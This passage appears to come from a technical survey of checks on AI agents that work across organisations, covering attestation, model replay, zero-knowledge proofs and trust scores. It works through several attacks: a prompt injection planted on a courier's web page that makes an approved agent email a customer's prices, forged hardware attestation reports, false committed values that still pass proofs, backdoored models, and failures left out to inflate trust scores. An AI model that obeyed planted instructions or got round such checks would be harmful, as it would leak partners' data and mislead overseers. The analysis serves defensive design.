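| Identity and certificates | 61% |
| The above, plus model, tools and system prompt | 76% |
| The above, plus rules for each database call | 84% |

For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only some of these configurations and filled in the other values by reasoning. On the other 11 attacks, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

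Results for individual types of attack differ widely from the average. The system stopped all attacks that secretly swapped the agent's model, up from none. It stopped 71% of attempts to make one organisation change its records on another's orders, up from 16%. But it stopped only 52% of prompt injections and 32% of requests that combined private data from two offices, because none of the blocking checks targets these. Requests that combine private data look the same as legitimate work involving several offices, so the system flags them for later review.

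The models tested were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might refuse more attacks without any checks. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested. Shares for attacks that no check targeted varied by 10 to 25 points between configurations, so small differences are weak evidence, though the largest gains far exceed that range.

Nguyen and Husain also acknowledge that their simulation verifies the model, tools and prompt only of the first agent a request reaches. If that agent delegates the request, the later agents aren't verified this way, even in another organisation. When a request crosses to a partner organisation, the only entry check is whether the partner has been revoked. The database rules still apply to every call, so an altered agent further down the chain couldn't write to another organisation's records. But it could misuse anything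 it is allowed to read, and the rules let organisations read each other's data by default, so B's request for the order file would pass.

The released software is also meant to let the receiving organisation check what the calling agent runs, which would help A assess B. Nguyen and Husain found no other open-source tool that does this. However, their results come from the simulation, which checked the receiving agent instead, so they don't show how well checking the caller works.

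### A test of following data along a chain

Pathak and Jain's system tracks data through an entire chain of agents. It labels each recorded operation with information including how sensitive the data is, which jurisdiction it comes from and which agents have handled it. A policy engine based on Open Policy Agent and its Rego language then applies 25 rules.

In one example, an order agent sends a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A separate guard on each agent would allow both transfers, because the first doesn't send data to the United States and nothing in the second shows that the data came from Europe. The system still has the data's history, so it can block the second transfer.

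They ran five agents that processed online orders and deliberately introduced four kinds of violation into 5% of operations. Over ten runs of 500 operations each, this gives 250 violations. They compared the system with four alternatives:

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Cedar rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
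| Guardrails around each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Pathak and Jain's system | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The comparison favours their system because the alternatives had no access to the data's history. Cedar could apply the same residency rule if another program supplied that history, much as A's payment rule relies on a program to track what A has read. So the experiment is better evidence for tracking data across agents than for this policy engine. The violations were also of known types at a fixed rate, and Pathak and Jain concede they don't know how the system would perform against agents that adapt.

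They consider a second figure, 99.7% on 12,000 recorded traces without planted violations, more representative of real use. But the roughly 37 failures they list are about 0.3% of all 12,000 traces, so if only some traces contained a violation, the share of violations prevented would be lower than 99.7%.

The timing is also hard to interpret. A violation counts as prevented only if the system blocks it before the operation finishes, yet the median delay of 127 milliseconds is measured from the end of the recorded operation. This matters for the order file, because blocking B just after it has read the prices achieves nothing.

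### What the protocols carry

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, ERC-8004 and two other protocols as of mid-2026. It mainly examines whether groups of agents could use them to make collective decisions, but some of its findings apply to A and B.

MCP carries tool calls and their results, and A2A carries profiles, tasks and messages, but neither specifies a tamper-evident log. An A2A extension adds identifiers that link related messages, which helps trace a request but doesn't prevent anyone from altering the record. None of the five protocols defines when an agent must refer a decision to a person. MCP lets a server request input from a user during a task, but A's company would have to write its own rule for referring the decision on an $800 payment to a manager. Only ERC-8004 has a reputation registry.

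Agent A can receive agent B's request over A2A but has to look up B's score elsewhere. Microsoft's toolkit does this through adapters. Before A gives B a task over A2A, the adapter checks A's stored record of B. For a tool call over MCP, it also checks B's capabilities. In the specification's example, an agent with a score of 800 passes the trust check but can't run a database query, because it only has permission to read data.

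Companies could send scores and receipts as ordinary message content, and A2A allows extensions that add data and procedures. However, Kang and Diponegoro found no governance extensions. Without an agreed format, B's supplier would have to support whichever format each buyer has chosen.

Commercial platforms have similar gaps. Kang and Diponegoro report that Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a registry, Cedar rules and audit logs but no trust scores or behavioural reputation. Hood's draft, *AGTP-TRUST*, envisages that credit bureaus such as TransUnion could become score providers, but it does not describe an existing service. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect their agents to outside ones on purpose. An unknown agent like B will therefore usually be refused, regardless of its score.

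### Reduced access, exclusion and lost deposits

When B breaks a rule, A's company can reduce its access, exclude it or take a deposit. Pathak and Jain's system combines the first two in five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine, numbered 0 to 4. The level depends on the type of violation and on how many the agent has committed recently:

level = min(4, starting level + ⌊recent violations / k⌋)

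With k = 2 and a starting level of 1, an agent reaches quarantine after six violations. If the violations come in a burst, the system quarantines the agent at once, and only a person can release it.

Gradual penalties reduce the harm from false alarms. When Pathak and Jain replaced the five levels with a choice between allowing and denying, the share of legitimate operations wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because borderline cases became refusals. This result favours gradual penalties for late deliveries or minor errors, though not for a leak of the price list.

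Exclusion prevents further harm faster, but it hurts an honest agent that is excluded by mistake. Pathak and Jain calculate that their system should wrongly quarantine an agent at most 3.08% of the time if errors are independent. In 10,000 simulations, this limit held only 84% of the time because errors often came in clusters. Exclusion also works only if B can't come back under another name.

A lost deposit is the only one of the three that takes money from B directly, and it still works if B never intended to deal with A again. It deters B only if

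probability of losing the deposit × deposit > gain from cheating

If a competitor would pay $2,000 for A's prices and A could prove one leak in ten, the deposit on a $500 order would have to exceed $20,000. Few honest suppliers would agree to that. Deposits make more sense where cheating is easy to prove, such as when an order never arrives. ERC-8004 supports a version of this for computing work, in which validators with money at stake repeat the calculation. But nobody can rerun a task to find out whether B kept a secret. A's company would do better to send B only the lines of the order file that B needs.

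## Proving which software ran

A's company can't install a monitor on the supplier's machine, but the processor in that machine can report which program it loaded. It signs the report with a key that the supplier shouldn't be able to extract. Server chips from Intel and AMD do this for a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators.

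### How hardware attestation works

Suppose the supplier runs B in a TEE and A wants to check it:

1. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the program and configuration loaded into it. This hash is the measurement.
2. A sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor puts the measurement and A's number into a report and signs it with its attestation key, which the chip's maker has certified.
4. A checks that the signature leads back to the maker, that the report contains A's number, and that the measurement equals an approved value.

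The random number stops the supplier from reusing a report from when it ran the approved software. The approved value has to come from someone who has examined the program, such as A's company or an auditor it trusts. Otherwise a matching measurement only shows that the program hasn't changed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the TEE, the maker's attestation service and the upkeep of the list of approved values.

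Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the two chips. The H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *πCreds* (2026) reports that the protection only slightly slows many language-model workloads, because most of the extra work is in moving data between processor and GPU.

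A TEE also encrypts the program's memory, so A could send the order file in a form that only the attested program can open. That would help against the employee who copies A's prices out of B's memory.

### What the measurement has to include

A report on B is only useful if it covers every part that can change what B does:

| Part of the agent | What the supplier could do if nobody measures it |
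|---|---|
| Model weights | Run a smaller, compressed or retrained model |
| System prompt | Add an instruction to collect customers' prices |
| Tools | Give B a new way to send data, or change the code behind an approved tool |
| Surrounding code | Skip a check, or copy the file before the model sees it |

Some of these changes are ordinary cost-cutting. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), model providers commonly modify prompts for commercial reasons, prune weights and lower numerical precision. If B uses a model through another company's API, a report on B's own machine doesn't cover the model. Zhou notes in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) that most such services don't offer the necessary hardware.

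Tools are especially hard to measure because agents can acquire them while running. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program and credentials stay the same, so existing checks don't detect the change. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the full tool list in the agent's certificate and comparing it with the agent's current tools before granting access. If they differ, the agent loses access until its principal authorises the change. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could replace the code without changing the hash.

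Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the tools at the start of each session and including them in the hardware measurement, though they call the idea speculative. A relies on someone's evaluation to approve these tools, and that person may have missed a flaw. Tools that are harmless separately may also allow data to leak when used together.

### An approved agent that still leaks

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that even when the measurement covers everything and matches the approved value, attested code amounts to attested behaviour only if the code is fixed and its execution is deterministic. Anyone who has read a program that looks up an address and prints a label knows what it will do, because it meets this condition, but an agent built on a language model does not meet it.

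Now B opens the courier's web page, follows the instruction planted there and emails A's prices to the attacker. The model, prompt and code are the approved ones, and so is the email tool, which B needs for confirming orders. The measurement doesn't include the web page because B fetched it after startup. If A asks for a new report a minute later, every check passes.

Making B deterministic wouldn't prevent this. B would always give the same reply to the same text, so it would leak the prices every time it read that page. A needs to be able to work out from the code how B will treat any page it might open, and nobody can do that for language models. So determinism matters less than Kurtz and Krawiecka's condition suggests, but their conclusion about agents holds.

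Their argument also suggests a better use of attestation. The supplier could put a small conventional program in the TEE and route all of B's outgoing messages through it. If this program sends delivery addresses to a fixed list of couriers and blocks everything else, A's company can read the code and know what it does. The planted line might still influence the model, but the email wouldn't leave the machine. The Trusted Agent Platform, a research design that Kurtz and Krawiecka describe, similarly runs several agents in one protected virtual machine and applies a policy to every tool call, model query and network request. An attested program of this kind would give A roughly the check that it can't install on the supplier's machine itself, though a price hidden in an address field could still get through.

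### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the attestation key staying inside the chip. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require physical access, because the attacker has to insert a device between the memory modules and their slots. Both work because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so repeated values are recognisable from outside.

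The TEE.fail attack obtained a key that certifies attestations on Intel's TDX, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). With such a key, a supplier could sign a report that B runs approved code while B runs something else on an unprotected machine. *πCreds* concludes that this completely invalidates the guarantees of attestation.

The weakness follows from a design choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs that give up resistance to physical attacks in order to protect terabytes of memory with very little slowdown. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older Intel design for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write.

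The makers say their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. AMD has introduced mitigations for some of the problems, but a complete fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so owners of existing machines can't get it as a software update.

That position is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine from a large cloud company and worries about the other tenants. It doesn't help A, because the supplier may have physical access to the machine and a motive to cheat. If B runs in the supplier's office and the supplier is willing to open the machine's case, a valid report is weak evidence of which software ran.

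A could instead accept reports only from machines in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating a machine endorse it alongside the chip maker, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking an attestation to the data centre where the program runs. A would then also have to trust the cloud company, but a large one has much more to lose from a false endorsement than an unknown supplier does.

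Guarding the building doesn't stop every attack, because some need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports using such an attack to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. A's company therefore also needs to track which chips attackers have broken and reject reports from those chips.

### Running the model again

A verifier can avoid relying on special hardware by rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. The outputs can't be expected to match exactly. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that ordinary floating-point results vary with the software routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. If a tiny difference changes one word, all later words may change too.

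Zhou therefore accepts a partial match. The main measure compares the two texts position by position:

CharMatch = positions with the same character / length of the longer text

"Ship Monday" and "Shipped Monday" match only in their first four character positions, so their CharMatch is 4/14, or 0.29. An early change in wording can therefore greatly lower the score of a reply that means nearly the same thing.

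Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with the setting that should make replies most repeatable. In 15,120 comparisons, two replies from the same model had an average CharMatch of 0.538, against 0.114 for replies from different models. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou cites a finding from *DiFR* (2025) that more than 98% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) are the same when the sampling settings are fixed. Zhou's figures are probably lower because CharMatch is a strict measure and the providers' machines differ.

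From these results, replay looks useful for some models and nearly useless for others. Zhou sets the threshold at 0.98 for code but 0.10 for prose, which is below the average match between different models. Zhou's figures imply that at the best single threshold, 0.146, the shares of honest replies rejected and substituted replies accepted add up to about 43%. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity and flags a reply if it fails any of them.

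Replay was much better at detecting deliberately altered models. Zhou trained three kinds of backdoor into three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ten test prompts detected the change 99.1% of the time on average, because the training had also shifted the models' replies to ordinary prompts. Zhou leaves open whether an attacker could make a stealthier change. In another test, an agent with a valid certificate and the right declared model returned text supplied by an attacker. Replay caught this because the CharMatch was 0.00, below the threshold of 0.85.

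More checks limit how often a substituted model can behave differently. If a model passes n independent checks, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most this share of similar requests:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After 200 passes, the limit is 2.3%, or about nine of B's 400 orders. A supplier that cheats only when a valuable price list arrives could stay well below that limit. The formula also requires every check to pass. If an honest model failed one check in ten because its wording varied, it would have only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row.

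Replay doesn't solve the malicious web page problem either. The recorded input includes the planted line, so an honest rerun would tend to produce the same leak and confirm that B ran its declared model. Zhou classes such attacks as ones the records can trace afterwards but not prevent.

The verifier also needs the same version of the model and the original input, which may contain confidential data. B must not be the only source of that input, so Zhou has the sender sign it too. If B receives text from another agent whose output nobody can check, replaying B shows only that B processed that text correctly. Each check repeats the model's work, so checking every reply at least doubles the computation.

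### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof lets A check the model's calculation without repeating it. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them so that the supplier can't swap models later. For each reply, the supplier proves that the committed model produces exactly that output from the input it was given.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. Many systems prove these sums with a method called sumcheck. The verifier sends random challenges, and each round halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A supplier that changed one product would almost certainly fail a challenge. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the proof shows that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

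Proving used to be far too slow for everyday use. In 2024, zkLLM took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's Sable now proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses only about 16 billion per token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a similar speed for the company Attestable, based on a vendor's blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its own results as alpha.

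| System | Parameters | Tokens processed per second of proving | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | one A100 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | one RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | one H100 |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 111 | one H100 |

The speeds aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and lengths of text differ. The systems also prove different things. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random word choices and the point where the model stops. FlashProve processes passages of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and by default each proof confirms only one output token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so it can't show that the supplier chose words fairly.

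At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is trivial next to a $500 order. But proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If B made 20 calls of this length to handle one order, the proofs would cost $1.28 and take one GPU about half an hour. That delay might be acceptable before a shipment, though not before every message. Each proof is also 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

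Exactness also has a drawback. Sable proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the supplier has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, its top-ranked next token matches the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, so many of the differences may be harmless. Still, test results for the original model don't automatically apply to the version that B runs.

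Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose the model's weights. This limits Sable to models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 MB.

Some methods need less computation because they prove only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all intermediate values and then reveals those along selected paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied a layer-by-layer version to a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. A supplier that alters only a small part of the calculation may escape such a check.

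Even a full proof covers only the step from prompt to reply. If the planted line in the prompt makes the model leak the prices, the proof correctly shows that the model produced that reply. The surrounding code could also obtain a proof for an order confirmation and then email the price list without using the model.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Hardware attestation | Re-execution | Proof of inference |
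|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The machine loaded an approved program | The declared model would probably have given a similar output | The committed model gives exactly this output for this input |
| Cost | Little slowdown for many workloads, but requires suitable chips | At least one more model run per output checked | 41 to 50 times the original computing time with Sable |
| Whom A must still trust | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and whoever approved the program | Whoever reruns the model and whoever recorded the input | Whoever recorded the input and whoever confirmed which model the commitment stands for |
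| Effect on the planted line | Can block the leak if the approved program includes a suitable filter | None | None |

Attestation seems the most useful of the three for the order file. Only attestation can restrict what happens to the prices after A has sent them, provided that B runs in a data centre A trusts and a simple attested program controls what leaves. Re-execution and proofs are better suited to disputes over a particular reply, such as whether the supplier used the model it advertised. For the $500 payment, the carrier's confirmation would be more useful to A, because none of the three shows that the goods exist.

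## Proving compliance without revealing the data

A can also protect the order file by not sending it. B may need only one fact from the file to know it has to lower its price, for instance that a rival has quoted A less than $480. B has little reason to take A's word for this while A is haggling. A zero-knowledge proof would let A convince B without revealing the quote.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working gateway for such proofs. In its test case, a trading agent prepares a $7.35 million order for a client whose limit is $10 million, and a risk agent in the same firm has to confirm that the order is within the limit. Normally the trading agent would either send the amount or just state that the order complies. Sending the amount discloses more than the risk agent needs, which is a legal problem in the EU because a private client's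 order is personal data. A bare statement is weak evidence, because a planted instruction could make the trading agent issue a false one.

### Hiding the amount in a commitment

The trading agent starts with a commitment, a value that fixes the amount v without revealing it:

C = vG + rH

G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. The number r is random and secret, so the same C could belong to any amount and reveals nothing about v. The agent also can't claim a different amount later, because it would first have to work out how G and H are related, which means reversing the multiplication.

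Commitments can be added and subtracted like ordinary numbers. The cap is public, so the gateway can compute a commitment to the room left under the cap:

cap × G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

This has the same form as C, with cap − v as the hidden number. The system counts in cents, so the cap is 1,000,000,000, v is 735,000,000 and cap − v is 265,000,000. The gateway doesn't need to know v or cap − v for this step.

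The agent then proves that v and cap − v both lie between 0 and 2^32 − 1 cents, or about $42.9 million. Both proofs are necessary because this arithmetic has no negative numbers. Values wrap around at a 76-digit number q, as a clock does at 12. For an order of $12.5 million, cap − v would be −250,000,000 cents, which wraps to q − 250,000,000. That is far outside the permitted range, so the agent can't produce the second proof. The first proof rules out negative orders. If a malicious agent committed to an order of −$5 million, cap − v would be $15 million, which is in range, but the agent couldn't prove that v is also in range.

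The simplest range proof writes the number in binary, commits to each of its 32 digits, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. Any number built from 32 such digits is in range. Gopalakrishna implemented this version mainly because it is easy to audit. The practical version uses Bulletproofs, a method from 2018 whose proofs grow by only 64 bytes when the number of digits doubles.

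### Tying the proof to one order

The trading agent must not be able to reuse a valid proof for another order. The gateway prevents this through the random challenge on which these proofs depend. Gopalakrishna illustrates the challenge with small numbers. Suppose a prover wants to show that it knows the secret x = 7 behind the public value y = 2^7 = 13, where every result is the remainder after division by 23:

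1. The prover picks a random number w = 3 and sends a = 2^3 = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e = 5.
3. The prover sends z = w + ex = 38, which reduces to 5 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The verifier checks that 2^z = a × y^e. Both sides equal 9.

The secret w masks x, so z doesn't reveal x. In practice, the prover computes the challenge itself, by hashing everything it would have sent up to that point, instead of waiting for one. The gateway requires the hash to include a one-time number (a nonce) that it has issued, the order's identifier, the rule and its version, and the identities of both agents. If someone attaches the proof to a different order, the hash produces a different challenge, say 6 instead of 5. The left side of the check is still 9, but the right side is now 8 × 13^6 = 2, so the check fails.

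The gateway accepts each nonce only once, so the agent can't submit the proof twice for the same order. Because the hash covers the rule's version, the agent can't use a proof it made before the firm lowered the cap.

Agents are not allowed to write their own rules. If they were, a hijacked agent might register a cap of 2^31 cents, about $21.5 million, and correctly prove that its $12.5 million order is below the cap. A governance team therefore signs every rule, and the gateway checks the signature when the team publishes the rule and again at each use. Letting the risk agent choose the cap would also be unwise, because each answer can halve the range of possible amounts. With well-chosen caps, 30 questions would reveal any amount up to $10 million to the cent.

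Neither MCP nor A2A has a field for such a proof. Gopalakrishna proposes one called zk-attach/v0, which holds the commitment, the proof, the rule's name and version, and the details of the request. It fits into an MCP tool call or an A2A message, and the prototype accepts both. The receiver refuses any governed request that lacks the attachment.

### How fast and how well tested

A range proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. A cap needs two range statements. By the paper's size formula, a combined proof of both would be 672 bytes long, and it should take about as long as a single 64-bit proof, which took 11.5 milliseconds to make and 1.8 to check. These times are still negligible next to a call to a language model. The digit-by-digit version took about 750 milliseconds for each step and produced 28.3 KB.

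All these figures come from one logged run on a single virtual processor, and Gopalakrishna presents them only as evidence of feasibility. The full sequence, from looking up the rule to writing the log entry, took about 1.5 seconds with the slow version. The equivalent time for the fast version is an estimate.

An agent can also combine many statements into one proof. Sixteen 64-bit statements fit into 928 bytes instead of 10,752 and take half as long to check, but the proof takes 173 milliseconds to make.

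The prototype behaved as intended in eleven adversarial experiments, which included altered proofs, proofs reused under another nonce or rule version, unsigned rules, an edited log entry and 2,000 random forgeries. It also passed nineteen further checks over MCP and A2A, including one that attached a valid proof to a different order. Random forgeries are a weaker test than a skilled attacker, and Gopalakrishna treats them as a check on the code, since the method's security rests on published mathematics.

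Even with the proofs, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which agent used which rule and when, and a burst of cap checks suggests that the firm is about to trade.

### Proving more than a number

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025), which predates the gateway, proposed using Halo2, a more general proof system, to prove that an agent complies with a policy. (The protocol is unrelated to AEGIS, the monitor for supercomputers.) In the paper's example, an agent proves that its clearance level minus the data's classification level is not negative, which is the same subtraction as in the cap proof.

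The paper reports a median of 2.79 seconds to make a proof, but no agent made one. The researchers had trouble building the cryptographic software, so they simulated up to 1,000 agents and drew each proof time from a log-normal distribution that they had set to give a median of about 2.79 seconds. The reported median is therefore an assumption, not a measurement of the protocol's speed. The paper also reports that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, though the attackers never changed their strategy. This shows that the protocol is secure if the cryptography works as assumed, which there was already little reason to doubt.

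*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) calls for a proof that a particular request satisfies the policy. The proof has to cover the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy together. If it left out the agent, another agent could use it, and if it left out the request, the same agent could use it for a different action.

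The prototype has the policy built in and covers the agent and its planned actions, but not yet the circumstances. On average, a proof took 352 milliseconds to make and 309 to check, and was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the software for every run, so they can't be compared with the gateway's. The proof system, Groth16, needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from that setup could forge proofs.

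The more useful part of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's work is probably its account of the limits of such proofs. A proof that a request is authorised doesn't show that the agent carries out that request. A could prove that a $500 payment to B complies with the policy and then send $5,000. They conclude that only evidence from the moment of execution, such as attested hardware or signed receipts, can show what the agent did. For payments, it is simpler to let the enforcement point release the money itself. If the encoded policy contains a mistake, a valid proof only shows compliance with the mistaken policy.

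*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, describes a proof that an action complied with a policy whose text also stays secret. The proof fixes who may carry out the action and when the permission expires. Keeping the policy secret would make it harder for a dishonest agent to stay just inside the thresholds. But an outsider who sees only the verdict can't distinguish a strict policy from one that permits everything.

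### A valid proof about a false number

Suppose the trading agent's order is $12.5 million, but the agent commits to $7.35 million. Both range proofs are still correct, and the gateway approves the order. Similarly, A could invent a rival quote of $450 and prove that it is below $480. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The proof is about the committed value and doesn't show that this value matches the firm's records. The order's identifier doesn't help, because it specifies which order the proof is about but not the order's size.

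The gap also affects trust scores. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a score based partly on how often an agent's zero-knowledge proofs pass verification. A smart contract would revoke the agent's credentials if its score fell too low. An agent that always commits to numbers chosen to pass, whether or not they are true, would have a perfect pass rate.

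One remedy is to run the proving program next to the database that holds the orders and have the database sign the commitment. The trading agent then never handles the amount. If the firm can't change its database that much, the database can give the agent the amount with a signature that covers the commitment. The agent then sees the amount, but the other agents don't. Both options require trusting whoever runs the database, which may be acceptable within one firm, but B would have no reason to trust a database that A's company runs.

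Gopalakrishna's more ambitious remedy uses hardware attestation to show which program read the amount. The trading firm would run the proving program in a trusted execution environment, and the steps would be as follows:

1. The gateway issues one nonce for both the attestation and the proof.
2. The program reads the amount and commits to it.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the program's measurement and a hash of the commitment, the rule, its version, the nonce and the order's identifier.
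4. The program includes a hash of this report in the challenge for its range proofs.
5. The gateway checks the report, the measurement, the nonce and the proof.

Step 3 ties the report to the commitment, so nobody can attach a genuine report to another number. Step 4 ties the proof to the report, so nobody can pair a valid proof with a report about a different program. The governance team also signs the approved measurement, so a hijacked agent can't substitute its own proving program.

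The construction passed its tests, but only with a mock attestation authority. Anyone can derive the mock's signing key, so the tests show that the parts work together but provide no evidence of security against a real attacker. Gopalakrishna has not yet run the construction on real hardware or measured its overhead there. An attestation document can take several kilobytes, compared with 608 bytes for a range proof. Every time the firm rebuilds the proving program, the program's measurement changes and the governance team has to approve it again.

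Even real hardware would solve only part of the problem, because the report shows which program made the commitment but not what data the program received. In Amazon's version of such an environment, all data passes through the surrounding machine, whose owner could substitute a false amount. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna specifies an encrypted connection from the database directly into the protected area, with the database's identity fixed in the measured program. The prototype doesn't include this yet. Even with that connection, the proof would confirm a wrong amount if an employee had typed it into the database.

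### When the answer depends on an outside source

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) found a more general version of this difficulty. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers claims that someone can check only by consulting an outside source, such as a doctor, a laboratory or the web. In one example, a company wants to convince a partner that a drug molecule it designed passes certain laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. The paper proves that no method can do this for every such claim, even if the partner spends far more time on the check than the original computation took.

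One can picture the proof as a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. If there are 20 tests and 2^20 molecules (about a million), and each result is a random pass or fail, a molecule has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 tests, and about 37% of such tables contain no molecule that passes them all. The partner can look up any result, but only by naming the molecule.

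If no molecule in the table passes all 20 tests, a cheat can pick one at random, pretend that it passed them all, and otherwise follow the honest company's method exactly. A partner that never looks up that molecule receives the same messages and test results as it would if the claim were true, so it accepts. To catch cheats reliably, the partner must therefore look up that molecule, which means knowing which one it is, so an honest company would lose its secret too. Adding a second AI system that argues against the claim doesn't avoid the problem.

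The theorem rules out only a universal method for private checks, and its proof assumes the source's answers are unpredictable. It doesn't affect the cap proof, because that proof takes the committed amount as given and doesn't use the database.

Chiesa and colleagues also show that having the source sign each answer together with the question removes the obstacle. The company collects the signed test results and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a complete set, that every signature is valid, and that every result is a pass. The partner can be sure the answers are genuine without asking the laboratory anything, so it learns nothing else about the molecule. This works for every computation of this kind and needs only a standard assumption about hash functions, though they give a mathematical construction and no measurements. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the partner has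 to trust it to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key.

For B, the source could be a carrier that signs its delivery confirmations. B could then prove that the carrier delivered an earlier order on time without revealing the customer's name or address. This is essentially the same remedy as having a database sign its commitments. A still needs a signer it trusts, as it does with the evidence for a single payment.

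### Proving a trust score over a private record

A public record of B's orders would let A recompute B's score but would expose B's customers. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) argues that a ledger that records every interaction is a form of surveillance, and suggests that agents show signed statements about past work that don't name the other party. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), a draft extension to ERC-8004, would let an agent prove that its total score exceeds a threshold without revealing any single rating.

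The proof itself could be cheap. Under the Beta rule, A's condition for payments, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2) ≥ 0.9 for r successes and s failures, simplifies to:

r − 9s − 8 ≥ 0

If B commits to r and s, A can compute a commitment to the left-hand side, as the gateway does for cap − v. B then proves that r, s and the left-hand side all lie in the permitted range. With 392 successes and 8 failures, the left-hand side is 312, so B passes. A learns neither the number of orders nor the exact score.

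But A also needs to know that r and s count real orders. Even if B proves that its totals come from outcomes its customers signed, it can leave out failures, just as it could with a Merkle tree. Compare B with a much worse agent that has failed 100 times:

| Record used for the proof | Successes | Failures | r − 9s − 8 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, complete | 392 | 8 | 312 | yes |
| Worse agent, complete | 392 | 100 | −516 | no |
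| Worse agent, 58 failures left out | 392 | 42 | 6 | yes |

The worse agent's true score is 0.80. Zero knowledge makes the omission harder to spot, because A can't check the entries for a missing customer.

Chiesa and colleagues' construction suggests one way to prevent this. In their scheme, the computation determines which questions the prover must ask, so the prover can't skip an unwelcome answer. If customers' outcomes were numbered consecutively, the proof could require a signed outcome for every order from 1 to N. Someone other than B would then have to sign N. A marketplace that handles all of B's payments could do that, but on the open internet perhaps nobody sees all of B's orders.

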